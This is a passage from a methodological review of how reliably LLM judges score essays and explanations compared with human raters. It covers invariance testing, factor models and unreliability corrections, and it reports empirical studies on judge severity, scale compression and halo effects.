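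Even scalar invariance does not make individual scores interchangeable. Suppose people mark half of a school's explanations and the judge marks the other half, with explanations assigned at random. Sočan shows that a student marked by people and a student marked by the judge who have the same total score have the same expected standing on the factor only if the two sources also have the same omega, the share of variance in total scores that comes from the factor. If omega is .70 for people and .90 for the judge, a total that at face value puts a student 2 units above average implies an expected standing of 1.4 units above average if it came from people but 1.8 if it came from the judge, because chance error is likely to account for more of an extreme human score.

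Equal amounts of error may also have different causes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), expert human raters' errors came mainly from the items and how they applied to particular observations. These sources accounted for only 15 percent of the error variance for language models, whose errors depended more on combinations of model and prompt.

### When both sources score the same cases

Önen and Taşdelen Yayvak (2019) ran the sequence of invariance tests on human raters in *Investigation of Interrater Reliability in The Evaluation of Foreign Language Writing Skills*. Three raters scored the same 267 English paragraphs by students at a Turkish university, giving each paragraph 0 to 4 on ten criteria. The researchers expected two factors, task achievement and use of language. Their first model fitted poorly, so they moved one criterion from use of language to task achievement.

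They then treated the three raters as three groups. Making the loadings equal hardly changed the fit (a chi-square difference of 9.86 on 20 degrees of freedom), but making the intercepts equal worsened it greatly (130.45 on 20). The largest gap was in mechanics (punctuation and capitalisation), where the intercepts were 3.06, 2.76 and 3.19. They concluded that the raters had the same dimensions and units but started from different levels.

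Standard multi-group tests assume that each group contains different cases, but in this design every paragraph appears three times. Most comparisons of people with LLM judges would have the same problem. Tagliabue and Lanz (2014), who studied young adults describing their relationships with their mother, father and partner, warn in *Exploring social and personal relationships* that such tests are inaccurate when the observations are not independent.

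Treating the human and model ratings as separate groups gives the wrong standard error. Suppose a teacher and a judge score the same 200 explanations, each with a standard deviation of 2, and their scores correlate at .80. If the judge's average is 0.3 points lower, an analysis that assumes separate groups gives the gap a standard error of 0.20, so the gap is not significant. The correct standard error for paired scores is 0.09, and the gap is more than three times that. Here the faulty analysis makes a real difference in severity harder to find, so a failed scalar test like the one on the Turkish paragraphs is more convincing than a passed one.

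A more basic defect is that the multi-group model uses only the averages and covariances within each group, so it never compares the two scores of the same explanation. If someone shuffled the teacher's scores among the students and presented them as an LLM judge's, they would pass every invariance test perfectly, although they would have nothing to do with what each student wrote.

### A factor for each source

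The alternative is to treat each explanation as one case with two sets of scores. A single model then has one factor for the human ratings and another for the judge's:

$$x_{ni}^{(h)} = \nu_i^{(h)} + \lambda_i^{(h)}\,\theta_n^{(h)} + \varepsilon_{ni}^{(h)} \qquad\qquad x_{ni}^{(m)} = \nu_i^{(m)} + \lambda_i^{(m)}\,\theta_n^{(m)} + \varepsilon_{ni}^{(m)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between $\theta^{(h)}$ and $\theta^{(m)}$ measures how similarly the two sources rank the explanations after random error is removed. Analysts can still test the loadings, intercepts and error variances for equality. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) set out this framework in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*. They used data on about 710 Spanish schoolchildren, each rated by their mother, father and teacher on the same symptoms of attention deficit and hyperactivity.

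The model needs to let the errors for the same criterion correlate across sources. An explanation may be unusually clear for its overall quality, and if both the teacher and the judge notice this, both clarity scores will be higher than their factors predict. A model without these error correlations may fit badly, or it may count the agreement as part of the factors, which makes $\rho$ too high. Geiser and colleagues account for the agreement with an extra factor for every criterion except one, which serves as the reference.

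The central test is whether $\rho$ equals 1. The analyst fits the model twice, once with $\rho$ free and once with $\rho$ fixed at 1, and compares the fits. The judge in the worked example would pass because its standings are a rescaled copy of the human ones. The shuffled judge, with $\rho$ near 0, would fail badly.

Two measures can correlate highly and still fail a test of whether they measure the same construct. SAS's *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables*, a software manual, analyses data from 1957 in which 649 people took four vocabulary tests, two with generous time limits and two under time pressure. The factors for the two kinds of test correlated at about .90, but the manual rejects both models that fixed the correlation at 1. Time pressure apparently affected the speeded scores in a way that vocabulary did not explain.

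*A note on testing perfect correlations in SEM* (2005) warns that researchers have not always tested for perfect correlations correctly or completely. For example, if a study has separate accuracy and clarity factors for human and model ratings, and the two accuracy factors are really one, they must also correlate equally with each clarity factor. Fixing only the correlation between the accuracy factors at 1 leaves out this requirement. Also, because 1 is the highest possible correlation, the usual p-value is too large if the software does not let the estimate exceed it.

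A $\rho$ below 1 does not always mean that the LLM judge measures a different construct from people in general. If one teacher scored every criterion, that teacher's general impression of each explanation affects all the scores, so the factor model includes it in the human factor and not in the error. A second teacher might also have a $\rho$ below 1 with the first. It helps to use several human raters, instead of several criteria from one rater, as the indicators of the human factor, and to estimate $\rho$ between two separate human panels. *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data* (Eid, Geiser and Koch, 2025) distinguishes interchangeable raters, such as students rating the same professor, from structurally different ones, such as a parent and a teacher. Teachers drawn from one pool are close to interchangeable, but an LLM judge is better treated as structurally different until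 the evidence shows otherwise.

Geiser and colleagues describe a way to study the difference between the human and judge factors when $\rho$ is below 1. The analyst uses the human factor as the reference and predicts the judge's factor from it. If $\rho$ is .80, the human factor accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the judge's factor, and the remaining 36 percent is specific to the judge. The analyst can then correlate this remainder with the length of the explanations, or with the remainder for a second judge. A high correlation between two judges' remainders would indicate that they depart from people in the same direction. These calculations need only configural invariance because they do not depend on the units of the human or judge ratings.

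### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

A factor model removes random error as part of the analysis. When a study reports only total scores and their reliabilities, the classical correction does a similar job:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_h \times \text{rel}_m}}$$

If the standings have a variance of 1 and human and judge errors each have a variance of 0.25, the observed correlation between human ratings and those of the judge with a loading of 0.6 falls from 1 to .69. The reliabilities are .80 for people and .59 for the judge, whose compressed scores contain less signal for the same amount of noise. Dividing .69 by the square root of .80 × .59 restores the correlation of 1. The same formula in reverse gives the .90 that the two panels' estimates of the news summaries should have reached.

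Some researchers compare the observed correlation with a ceiling without adjusting it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the square root of an intraclass correlation as the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with the average human rating.

Neither method rules out a systematic bias. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriate language learners' replies are, uses artificial data in which length raises the model scores but not the human scores. The average of three simulated human raters has a reliability of .87, and the combined model score correlates at .88 with that average. Correcting only for measurement error in the human ratings raises the correlation to .94. Despite its length bias, the model score meets every conventional standard of agreement in the tutorial, including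 the one for the difference in means, which is only .01 standard deviations.

The corrected correlation also depends heavily on which reliability estimates are used. If the observed correlation is .60 and the reliabilities are .64 and .90, the corrected value is .79. If a poor estimate puts the human reliability at .40, the corrected value becomes 1.00, and the researcher may conclude that the constructs are identical. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in models, reports overcorrection for short subscales whose reliabilities were underestimated. It also caps corrected values at 1, which is common practice, but a value above 1 is a useful sign that a reliability estimate is probably too low.

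The opposite error is likely for LLM judges. Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability coefficient, depends on how strongly scores on different items correlate. A judge with a strong halo effect, where one impression drives every score, will therefore have a high alpha. Something similar happens when models answer questionnaires themselves. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models simulating survey respondents had a higher alpha than people in 79 percent of the combinations of model and subscale, although their answers to a typical item varied only about half as much as people's. Alpha, agreement between raters and stability over repeated runs each treat different things as error, so a corrected correlation is hard to interpret unless the study names the coefficient it used.

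### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

If people and a judge both score several criteria, the correlations between criteria are informative too. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix to show all the correlations together. In the invented example below, the traits are accuracy and clarity, the methods are the teacher and the judge, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

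| | Teacher: accuracy | Teacher: clarity | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher: accuracy** | (.80) | | | |
| **Teacher: clarity** | .40 | (.75) | | |
| **Judge: accuracy** | .60 | .45 | (.92) | |
| **Judge: clarity** | .50 | .55 | .85 | (.90) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix, but the judge's ratings of accuracy and clarity correlate at .85, which is higher than both of the teacher's reliabilities. Correlations between the two sources on the same trait should be substantial and should exceed those between the two sources on different traits. The same-trait correlations, .60 and .55, are only slightly higher than the different-trait correlations, .50 and .45.

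Correlations between the judge and the teacher on the same trait should also exceed the correlations between different traits scored by the same source. The judge's accuracy and clarity scores correlate at .85, which is far too high, since its accuracy scores correlate less strongly with the teacher's accuracy scores. Correcting for unreliability raises the .85 to .93. When the scores are standardised, the difference between the judge's accuracy and clarity scores correlates at only .33 with the same difference in the teacher's scores.

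Campbell and Fiske compared observed correlations, which contain different amounts of measurement error. Geiser and colleagues prefer factor models with several indicators for every combination of trait and source, because these models correct for the error and can include average ratings. A correlation matrix contains no averages, so it cannot show whether one source rates more severely than another.

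### Criteria that behave differently

Item response theorists usually describe a failure of invariance as differential item functioning, meaning that cases from different groups have different chances of a given score on an item even when they have the same standing on the construct. Baghaei and colleagues match an unequal intercept to uniform differential functioning, where the item is harder for one group at every level of the construct. They match an unequal loading to the non-uniform kind, where the size of the gap changes with the level. When the groups are raters, the uniform kind is much the same as a rater-by-item interaction in the Rasch model.

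If only some criteria differ, analysts can settle for partial invariance, letting the parameters of those criteria vary while keeping those of the remaining criteria, the anchors, equal across sources. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) applies this method to survey data. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on a standard set of child-rearing questions used to measure authoritarianism. The gap shrank but did not disappear after Zheng allowed for differences in how the two groups used the answer categories.

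Zheng stresses that at least one item has to be invariant, since otherwise a difference in the construct can't be distinguished from a shift in the items. The same ambiguity affects severity. Suppose the judge scores accuracy one point lower than people do and clarity the same. If clarity is the anchor, meaning the criterion assumed to be invariant, the judge is as strict as people in general but unusually strict about accuracy. If accuracy is the anchor, the judge is one point stricter in general but lenient about clarity. The scores fit both descriptions equally well. More criteria make it easier to see which one is the exception, but the choice of anchors still needs a reason from outside the data, such as that a criterion leaves little room for judgment.

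### Cut-offs, ordered categories and sample size

With large samples, chi-square tests reject models over trivial differences, so most researchers also use fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the scores are unrelated, and values near 1 indicate good fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, and values near 0 indicate good fit. The cut-offs are conventions and vary between studies. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) accepts a stricter level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than .015, while Baghaei and colleagues allow the RMSEA to rise by up to .05 when testing for equal loadings.

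The Turkish study shows how much the choice of fit criterion can matter. Its least restrictive partial scalar model had a CFI of .97, against .98 for the model that held only the loadings equal. It might have passed a test based on the change in CFI, but Önen and Taşdelen Yayvak relied on the chi-square difference and reported no evidence of even partial scalar invariance.

The choice of statistical framework can also change whether a scale is judged invariant. Baghaei and colleagues applied factor analysis and item response theory to 33 questionnaire scales from 32 education systems. Most of the scales appeared invariant under the item response models, but several failed at the configural level under the factor models. The researchers caution that the two methods do not test exactly the same hypotheses.

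Most rubrics use a few ordered categories, and the linear factor model only approximates such scores. The version for ordered categories assumes a continuous judgment behind each score and estimates the thresholds at which the score moves to the next category. Scalar invariance then requires these thresholds to be equal for human and model ratings.

LLM judges and people can use rating categories so differently that the thresholds between them become hard to estimate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports how often each score occurs in SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. For factual consistency, people gave the top score of 5 in 89 percent of cases, while Gemini-Pro, an early Google model, did so in 18 percent. If the underlying judgments follow a normal curve, the threshold for a 5 is about 1.2 standard deviations below the average for people and 0.9 above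 it for the model. For fluency, people gave a 5 in 88 percent of cases and Gemini-Pro almost never did, so the model's threshold for a 5 is nearly impossible to estimate. Merging 4 and 5 would solve this estimation problem, but it would also hide the main difference between people and the model. Thresholds can also shift with the prompt. When the prompt for a related model, Gemini-Flash, included four scored examples, its share of 5s for fluency rose from 1 to 68 percent. A test of invariance therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

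Small samples create the opposite risk, because a test with little data will rarely reject anything. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) measures how often a test of model fit detects an additional error shared by all the judges in a panel. With 500 cases, the detection rate was 6 percent, no better than the rate of false alarms. It rose to 16 percent with 2,000 cases and 99 percent with 10,000, but few studies have human scores for that many cases.

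A non-significant result therefore does not show that people and a judge are equivalent. Suppose the judge's average is 0.2 points below the teacher's, with a standard error of 0.2. The difference is not significant, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.53 points below the teacher to 0.13 above. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets the largest difference that would be harmless, say half a point, and concludes that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit. This judge narrowly fails the test because the interval extends past half a point below the teacher. The same approach works for loadings and for $\rho$, where the researcher might require the whole interval to lie above .95.

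### Published comparisons of people and models

Studies that run the full sequence of invariance tests on human and LLM ratings of the same cases are hard to find. Most related work tests models as respondents, by having them answer questionnaires themselves. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* uses the configural, metric, scalar and strict steps to compare real questionnaire answers with answers simulated by language models. Treating real and simulated respondents as separate groups is appropriate there, because a simulated respondent is not a second record of a real one. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares factor loadings between people and models on a personality questionnaire. It argues that a failure of invariance means either that the test is flawed or that personality, if models have one at all, works differently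 in them. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) argues that plausible correlations between a model's scale scores mean something only if its answers have a meaningful factor structure.

These results cannot replace tests of raters, because a model may give incoherent answers about its own personality and still score other people's explanations well. V Ganesan, Schwartz and Flek (2024) studied a task closer to rating. They had GPT-4 estimate symptoms of depression from people's writing and examined how the estimated symptoms related to one another, which bears on the configural question.

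Research on LLM judges more often assumes a shared construct than tests for one. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) assumes that each response has a single underlying human preference score and uses measurable features of the responses to explain a judge's departures from it. This can help adjust scores, but the model has no separate judge factor, so it can't test how strongly such a factor correlates with the human one. The review *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that the most common check in that field is a comparison with reference scores for the same construct, which was used for 39 measurement tasks in 22 papers. Human labels or survey answers were the reference in 30 of those tasks.

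*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has part of the necessary design. In it, 151 people and a panel of LLM judges rated 300 language-model responses on the same five statements. The ratings suit a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but one statement per trait is too few to estimate separate loadings for each trait and source. SummEval has human and model scores for the same summaries on four criteria, which is enough for the two-source model if one treats the criteria as indicators of overall quality. However, human scores for consistency and fluency cluster near the top of the scale, so most of the information would have to come from coherence and relevance.

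## Essay experiments: how strict models are and how far their sub-scores run together

Public collections of student essays include scores from trained human raters, so they are convenient for studying LLM judges as raters. Sunkavalli (August 2026) ran the most complete experiment of this kind. Twelve judges scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, each essay at least three times, so the data allow separate estimates of severity, compression and halo. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 used different essays, prompts and models, and some of their results are more favorable to the judges.

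### The design of the largest experiment

The 977 Portuguese essays are practice answers for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Its rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. The 1,400 English essays come from ASAP, a collection of school essays from a 2012 scoring competition. Sunkavalli used 350 essays from each of four writing tasks. Two trained raters had independently scored each of these essays.

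The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3 32B. The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, so only eleven judges scored the English essays. The judges for each language scored every essay in that language, so plain averages are enough to compare their severity. The prompt called for only scores, in at most 100 tokens, so the results may not hold for judges that reason in writing before scoring.

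Sunkavalli pre-registered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before data collection began. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. The protection is incomplete because the dated protocol was in a version-control system that only Sunkavalli controlled, and the copy on a public registry dates from after the data collection. But Sunkavalli reports the failed predictions as prominently as the successful ones and lists the departures from the plan.

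### Severity

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point difference between them is about 44 points per criterion, slightly more than one step on the rubric. The judges' correlations with the human scores, however, were all between .47 and .56.

| Judge | Portuguese: average minus human (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Kappa | English: average minus human (% of score range, mean of four tasks) |
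|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | .24 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 | −31.4 |
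| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 | −18.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both correlated with the human scores at .53, but Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower. Correlation alone would give no reason to prefer either model, even though students would get very different marks from each. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in total scores. Another 14.3 percent came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and adding a constant to each judge's scores can't correct that.

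The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave them. If the websites' graders were generous, every judge would look too strict, so the claim that a judge is stricter than people depends on these graders. The 219-point spread and the order of the judges don't, because using a different reference would shift every judge's result by the same amount.

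Random error in the human scores also lowers the correlations. If the scores' reliability were .50, correcting for it would raise the range from .47–.56 to .66–.79, so the judges may differ more in how well they rank essays than the narrow uncorrected range suggests. The English essays give a better idea of what is achievable. Across the four tasks, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at .51 to .69, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at .62 to .77. On one task, the best judge's correlation was higher than the second rater's (.69 against .62).

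On the English essays, the judges differed in severity more than the two trained raters did. The raters' averages were only 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the score range apart, while the strictest and most lenient of the eleven judges were 15 to 33 percent apart. The extremes of eleven raters will normally be further apart than two raters are, so Sunkavalli compared standard deviations. On the first task, the judges' averages had a standard deviation of about 7.7 percent of the range. For two raters who differ by 0.7 percent, the standard deviation is about 0.5 percent (the difference divided by √2), so the judges' was roughly 15 times as large. On the other three tasks, it was 8 to 11 times as large.

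These ratios depend heavily on one pair of human raters, and two raters give a very imprecise estimate of how much trained raters vary. The 18 trained raters in the German examination analysed by Eckes varied much more, and the harshest and most lenient were 41 percent of the range apart. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the scales and the numbers of raters differ, but they suggest that the judges' spread is large compared with that of a well-matched pair, and not necessarily compared with that of trained raters in general.

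### How regression to the mean imitates compression

On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Strong scale compression could produce this pattern, but so could a judge that doesn't compress the scale at all.

Suppose equal numbers of explanations deserve a 4, a 6 and an 8. A teacher marks each one either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability, and a flawless judge always gives the deserved score. Grouping the explanations by the teacher's score gives the following averages:

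| Teacher's score | Average deserved score | Flawless judge minus teacher | Flawless judge minus a second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

The flawless judge seems to overrate weak work and underrate strong work because of regression to the mean. Explanations that the teacher scored very low are disproportionately ones the teacher marked too low, and the reverse is true at the top. Using one human rater to form the groups and another to measure the gap solves this. A second teacher's scores, if their errors are independent, average out to the deserved score in every group, so the false compression disappears, as the last column shows.

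Sunkavalli ran this check on the English essays, grouping them by the first rater's score and measuring how far each judge's scores were from the second rater's. A negative slope means that the judge's scores fall further below the second rater's on better essays.

| English task | Range of the scale | Median slope for the judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5 points | −0.72 | Compression for all 11 judges |
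| Set 2 | – | – | No compression |
| Set 7 | 12 points | −3.28 | Compression for all 11 judges |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | 25 points | +2.04 | The opposite of compression |

As a control, Sunkavalli put the first human rater in place of the judge. The slopes on sets 1 and 7 were then positive. Regression to the mean produces this result, because essays are in the top group partly because that rater scored them too generously. The judges' negative slopes on these sets therefore have another cause. The Portuguese figures have no such check, and Sunkavalli treats them as upper bounds.

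A negative slope from this check can come from a narrow range of scores, poor ranking, or both, and telling them apart requires the standard deviations. For example, a judge that gave 4s, 6s and 8s at random would average 6 in every group, so it would score 2 points above the second teacher in the bottom group and 2 points below in the top one, even though its scores would be as widely spread as the deserved ones.

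In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and tested the results on 608 of them. The models' marks averaged 11.6 above the human mark on assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 below it on those that people had marked 70 or more. Each assignment had a single agreed human mark, so the second-rater check was impossible.

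However, regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. When plotted against human marks, a flawless judge's scores would have a slope equal to the reliability of those marks, which is .40 in the example with the teacher. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers in British psychology degrees of .47 to .93 for compulsory units, and lower ones for some optional units. The models' slopes were only .25 to .30. At every university, the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks, with standard deviations 0.46 to 0.83 times as large. Their rank correlations with the human marks ranged from .34 to .67. The narrower spread and the different ranking probably both contributed to the shallow slopes.

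Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, also report compression for six older GPT and Llama models. They grouped the essays by the same human scores they compared the models with, so part of the compression must be regression to the mean. Two of their three collections are ASAP sets 1 and 7, where Sunkavalli's check confirmed compression for other models. The third has only one human score per essay.

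Length may be one cause. Mathew and colleagues found that models tended to score short, underdeveloped essays higher than people did, often with the comment that the essay at least addressed the question. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that length in ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of school essays, correlated at .71 with human scores but only .47 with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. They think the model followed the rubric more closely than people did. But the model may simply have given less credit for the fuller arguments that longer essays tend to contain, and the correlations can't distinguish these explanations.

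### The failed prediction about rankings

Severity lowers kappa, so ordering judges by kappa could place a strict judge too low even if it ranks essays well. Sunkavalli predicted that correcting for severity would reorder the judges. The test was to estimate each judge's severity on each criterion from half of the Portuguese essays, subtract it from the scores for the other half, round the results to permitted scores and recalculate the kappas.

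Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change in kappa was only .029. To see how large a change chance could produce, Sunkavalli repeatedly shuffled the severity corrections among the judges. In 5 percent of the shuffles, the largest change was at least .107, so the observed changes were well within the range of chance and the prediction failed.

This result does not rule out small changes in rank, because the test could detect only changes of about .11 or more. Before the correction, the first and fifth judges were only .031 apart, so many changes near the top would have been too small to detect. The choice of statistic affected the ranking more visibly. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest kappas, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation.

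### Halo and the choice of calibration

Sunkavalli measured halo by the residual correlations between criteria. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49. The figure for the human scores on the same essays was .48, higher than for eleven of the twelve judges, but Sunkavalli didn't know who gave those scores and so couldn't treat them as a rater's. Sunkavalli planned instead to compare the judges with the trained raters of ASAP sets 7 and 8, who had scored several traits of each essay.

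Those raters had values of .00 to .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, for a pooled value of .148. The judges' average was .116 higher, just over the planned margin of .10. By that comparison, the judges showed more halo than trained people, but the pooled value combines two very different groups of raters, and the judges' average was no higher than the set 8 raters' value. The judges and the human raters also scored different essays in different languages on different criteria, and some sets of criteria overlap more than others.

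After an independent reviewer pointed out this mismatch, Sunkavalli had eleven judges score the same traits of the same English essays. Sunkavalli then fitted the judges' scores together with those of the two human raters, separately for each set.

| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on Portuguese criteria, people on English traits | .15–.49 (mean .26) | .00–.07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
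| Follow-up on set 7, fitted together | .07–.36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Follow-up on set 8, fitted together | .27–.58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

With the same ratings calibrated differently, the human raters now appeared to show more halo than most of the judges. On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the higher of the two raters, and on set 8 only Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between them.

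The second comparison doesn't establish that people have more halo, either, because fitting two people together with eleven judges can make the people's residuals correlate. Sunkavalli also ordered the follow-up only after the planned comparison had come out against the judges, and acknowledges that the opposite result might not have prompted one. It therefore remains unclear whether people or judges have more halo. A convincing answer would need a comparison planned in advance on the same essays and traits, with a result that holds under more than one calibration, perhaps including one with equal numbers of people and judges.

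Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* that correlations with human scores on each trait cannot replace such a comparison. They used 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. They kept the 12 raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on every scale and calculated fair averages from their scores as the reference. The overall fair average correlated at .98 or more with the fair averages for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate.

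When the aspects are so closely related, a judge can do well on each of them by scoring overall quality. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated with the human scores for complexity at .93, but its complexity scores correlated with them at only .85. For willingness to communicate, the figures were .91 and .34. A single human rater showed the same pattern more weakly, with .76 and .74 for complexity. Llama 3.1 70B, however, predicted complexity and logicality better when asked about them directly. Still, a judge would often correlate better with the human scores for an aspect if it scored overall quality instead of that aspect.

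The human reference scores may contain a halo effect too. The raters gave their overall score before scoring the ten aspects, so their general impression could have influenced the aspect scores. Averaging across 12 raters reduces individual quirks but not any halo they share.

Bannò and colleagues propose a test that a judge can't pass by tracking general quality alone. They put all aspect scores on a common scale, then calculate how far each aspect of an essay lies above or below that writer's average. The judge has to identify the aspects that are unusually weak or strong for that writer. Its score combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision, and a judge that flagged every aspect would score about 12.

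| Rater | Finding relative weaknesses | Finding relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All the raters did better than 12, so their separate scores contain some information about a writer's profile. Bannò and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages support this only loosely, because just one of the three models beat the human rater on weaknesses, and a different model beat the human rater on strengths. Two human raters together outperformed all the models on average.

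### Stricter on grammar than on ideas

Several essay studies found that a judge's severity depended on the criterion. Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models on ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with human raters, scored cohesion only 0.12 points below them on average, but grammar 1.04 below and writing conventions 1.05 below. On a second collection of learner essays, it scored language 0.50 points below the human raters and content 0.18 above them.

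These figures come from a prompt that only named the criteria. When the prompt included the full rubric, the model became stricter on cohesion (0.55 points below human raters) and slightly less strict on grammar (0.95 below), so the difference between the two criteria shrank from 0.92 to 0.40 points.

*Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis from a 2026 education conference, found the same contrast in a model that was as severe overall as a human expert. The model was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions. Such differences can cancel out in the totals, as they did when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. Their overall marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but their marks for individual criteria differed considerably (Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026).

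The reason for the models' strictness on grammar is uncertain. Kucia and colleagues suggest that their models applied the standard of an idealised native speaker because the prompt didn't describe the writers, whereas human raters adjust their expectations for learners. If so, telling the models that learners wrote the essays should bring their scores closer to the human ones. Models may instead give more weight to the surface of a text. Mathew and colleagues found that models often marked down essays with the highest human score and mentioned minor errors in their feedback. An automatic checker flagged at least one error in every such essay. This evidence is limited because a model can only match a top score or go below it. The researchers also say that their explanation can't be tested with existing essay collections.

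Corsi and colleagues tested 33 surface features, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and error counts. Twenty correlated reliably with the average of the three models' marks, but only five did with the human marks. Averaging three models removes some random error, which by itself strengthens correlations. At two universities, most features correlated more strongly with the models' marks than with the human marks, but at the third only 14 of the 33 did.

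### Ten models on Chinese essays

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, obtained more favourable results. Thirty American college students of Chinese wrote 120 texts, each completing two story tasks and two email tasks. Two certified raters of the Advanced Placement Chinese examination and ten models scored each text from 0 to 6, overall and on three traits. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

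The two human raters agreed with each other on overall scores with kappas from .57 to .87 across the four tasks. On every task, at least one model agreed with one of the human raters better than the two raters agreed with each other. The researchers recommend GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and report that most of the models had no serious severity effect. Scores were also not compressed on the story tasks, where nine of the ten models spread their overall scores more widely than either human rater.

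These comparisons use only 30 texts per task, so a correlation of .70 has a standard error of about .10. Choosing the best of ten models for each task also favours models that scored well by chance. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) caution in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, that the small sample does not support ranking the models.

One of the two human raters prepared the models, giving them scored examples and detailed advice on how to apply the rubric. On both story tasks, all ten models had higher kappas with this rater than with the other. The models may have learned the first rater's standards, but the second rater was also more lenient, which would by itself lower the models' kappas with that rater.

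The favourable result on severity depends partly on where zero is set. Jiao and colleagues set it at the average of all twelve raters, ten of them models, and treated differences of more than 0.3 logits as important. In the overall scores, only ChatGPT 3.5, OpenAI o1 and Gemini 2.0 differed from zero by more than this. But the two human raters had severities of −0.81 and −0.20, an average of about −0.5. Eight of the ten models were more than 0.3 logits stricter than that average, and Gemini 2.0 was about 1.75 logits stricter. The two human raters themselves differed by 0.6 logits, so 0.3 is a demanding limit, but the models' greater strictness matches Sunkavalli's results.

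The pattern across traits is similar to the one in English essays. Averaged over the four tasks, the models scored language use about 0.6 points lower than the human raters did, and task completion and delivery each about 0.4 points lower.

### Why the studies disagree

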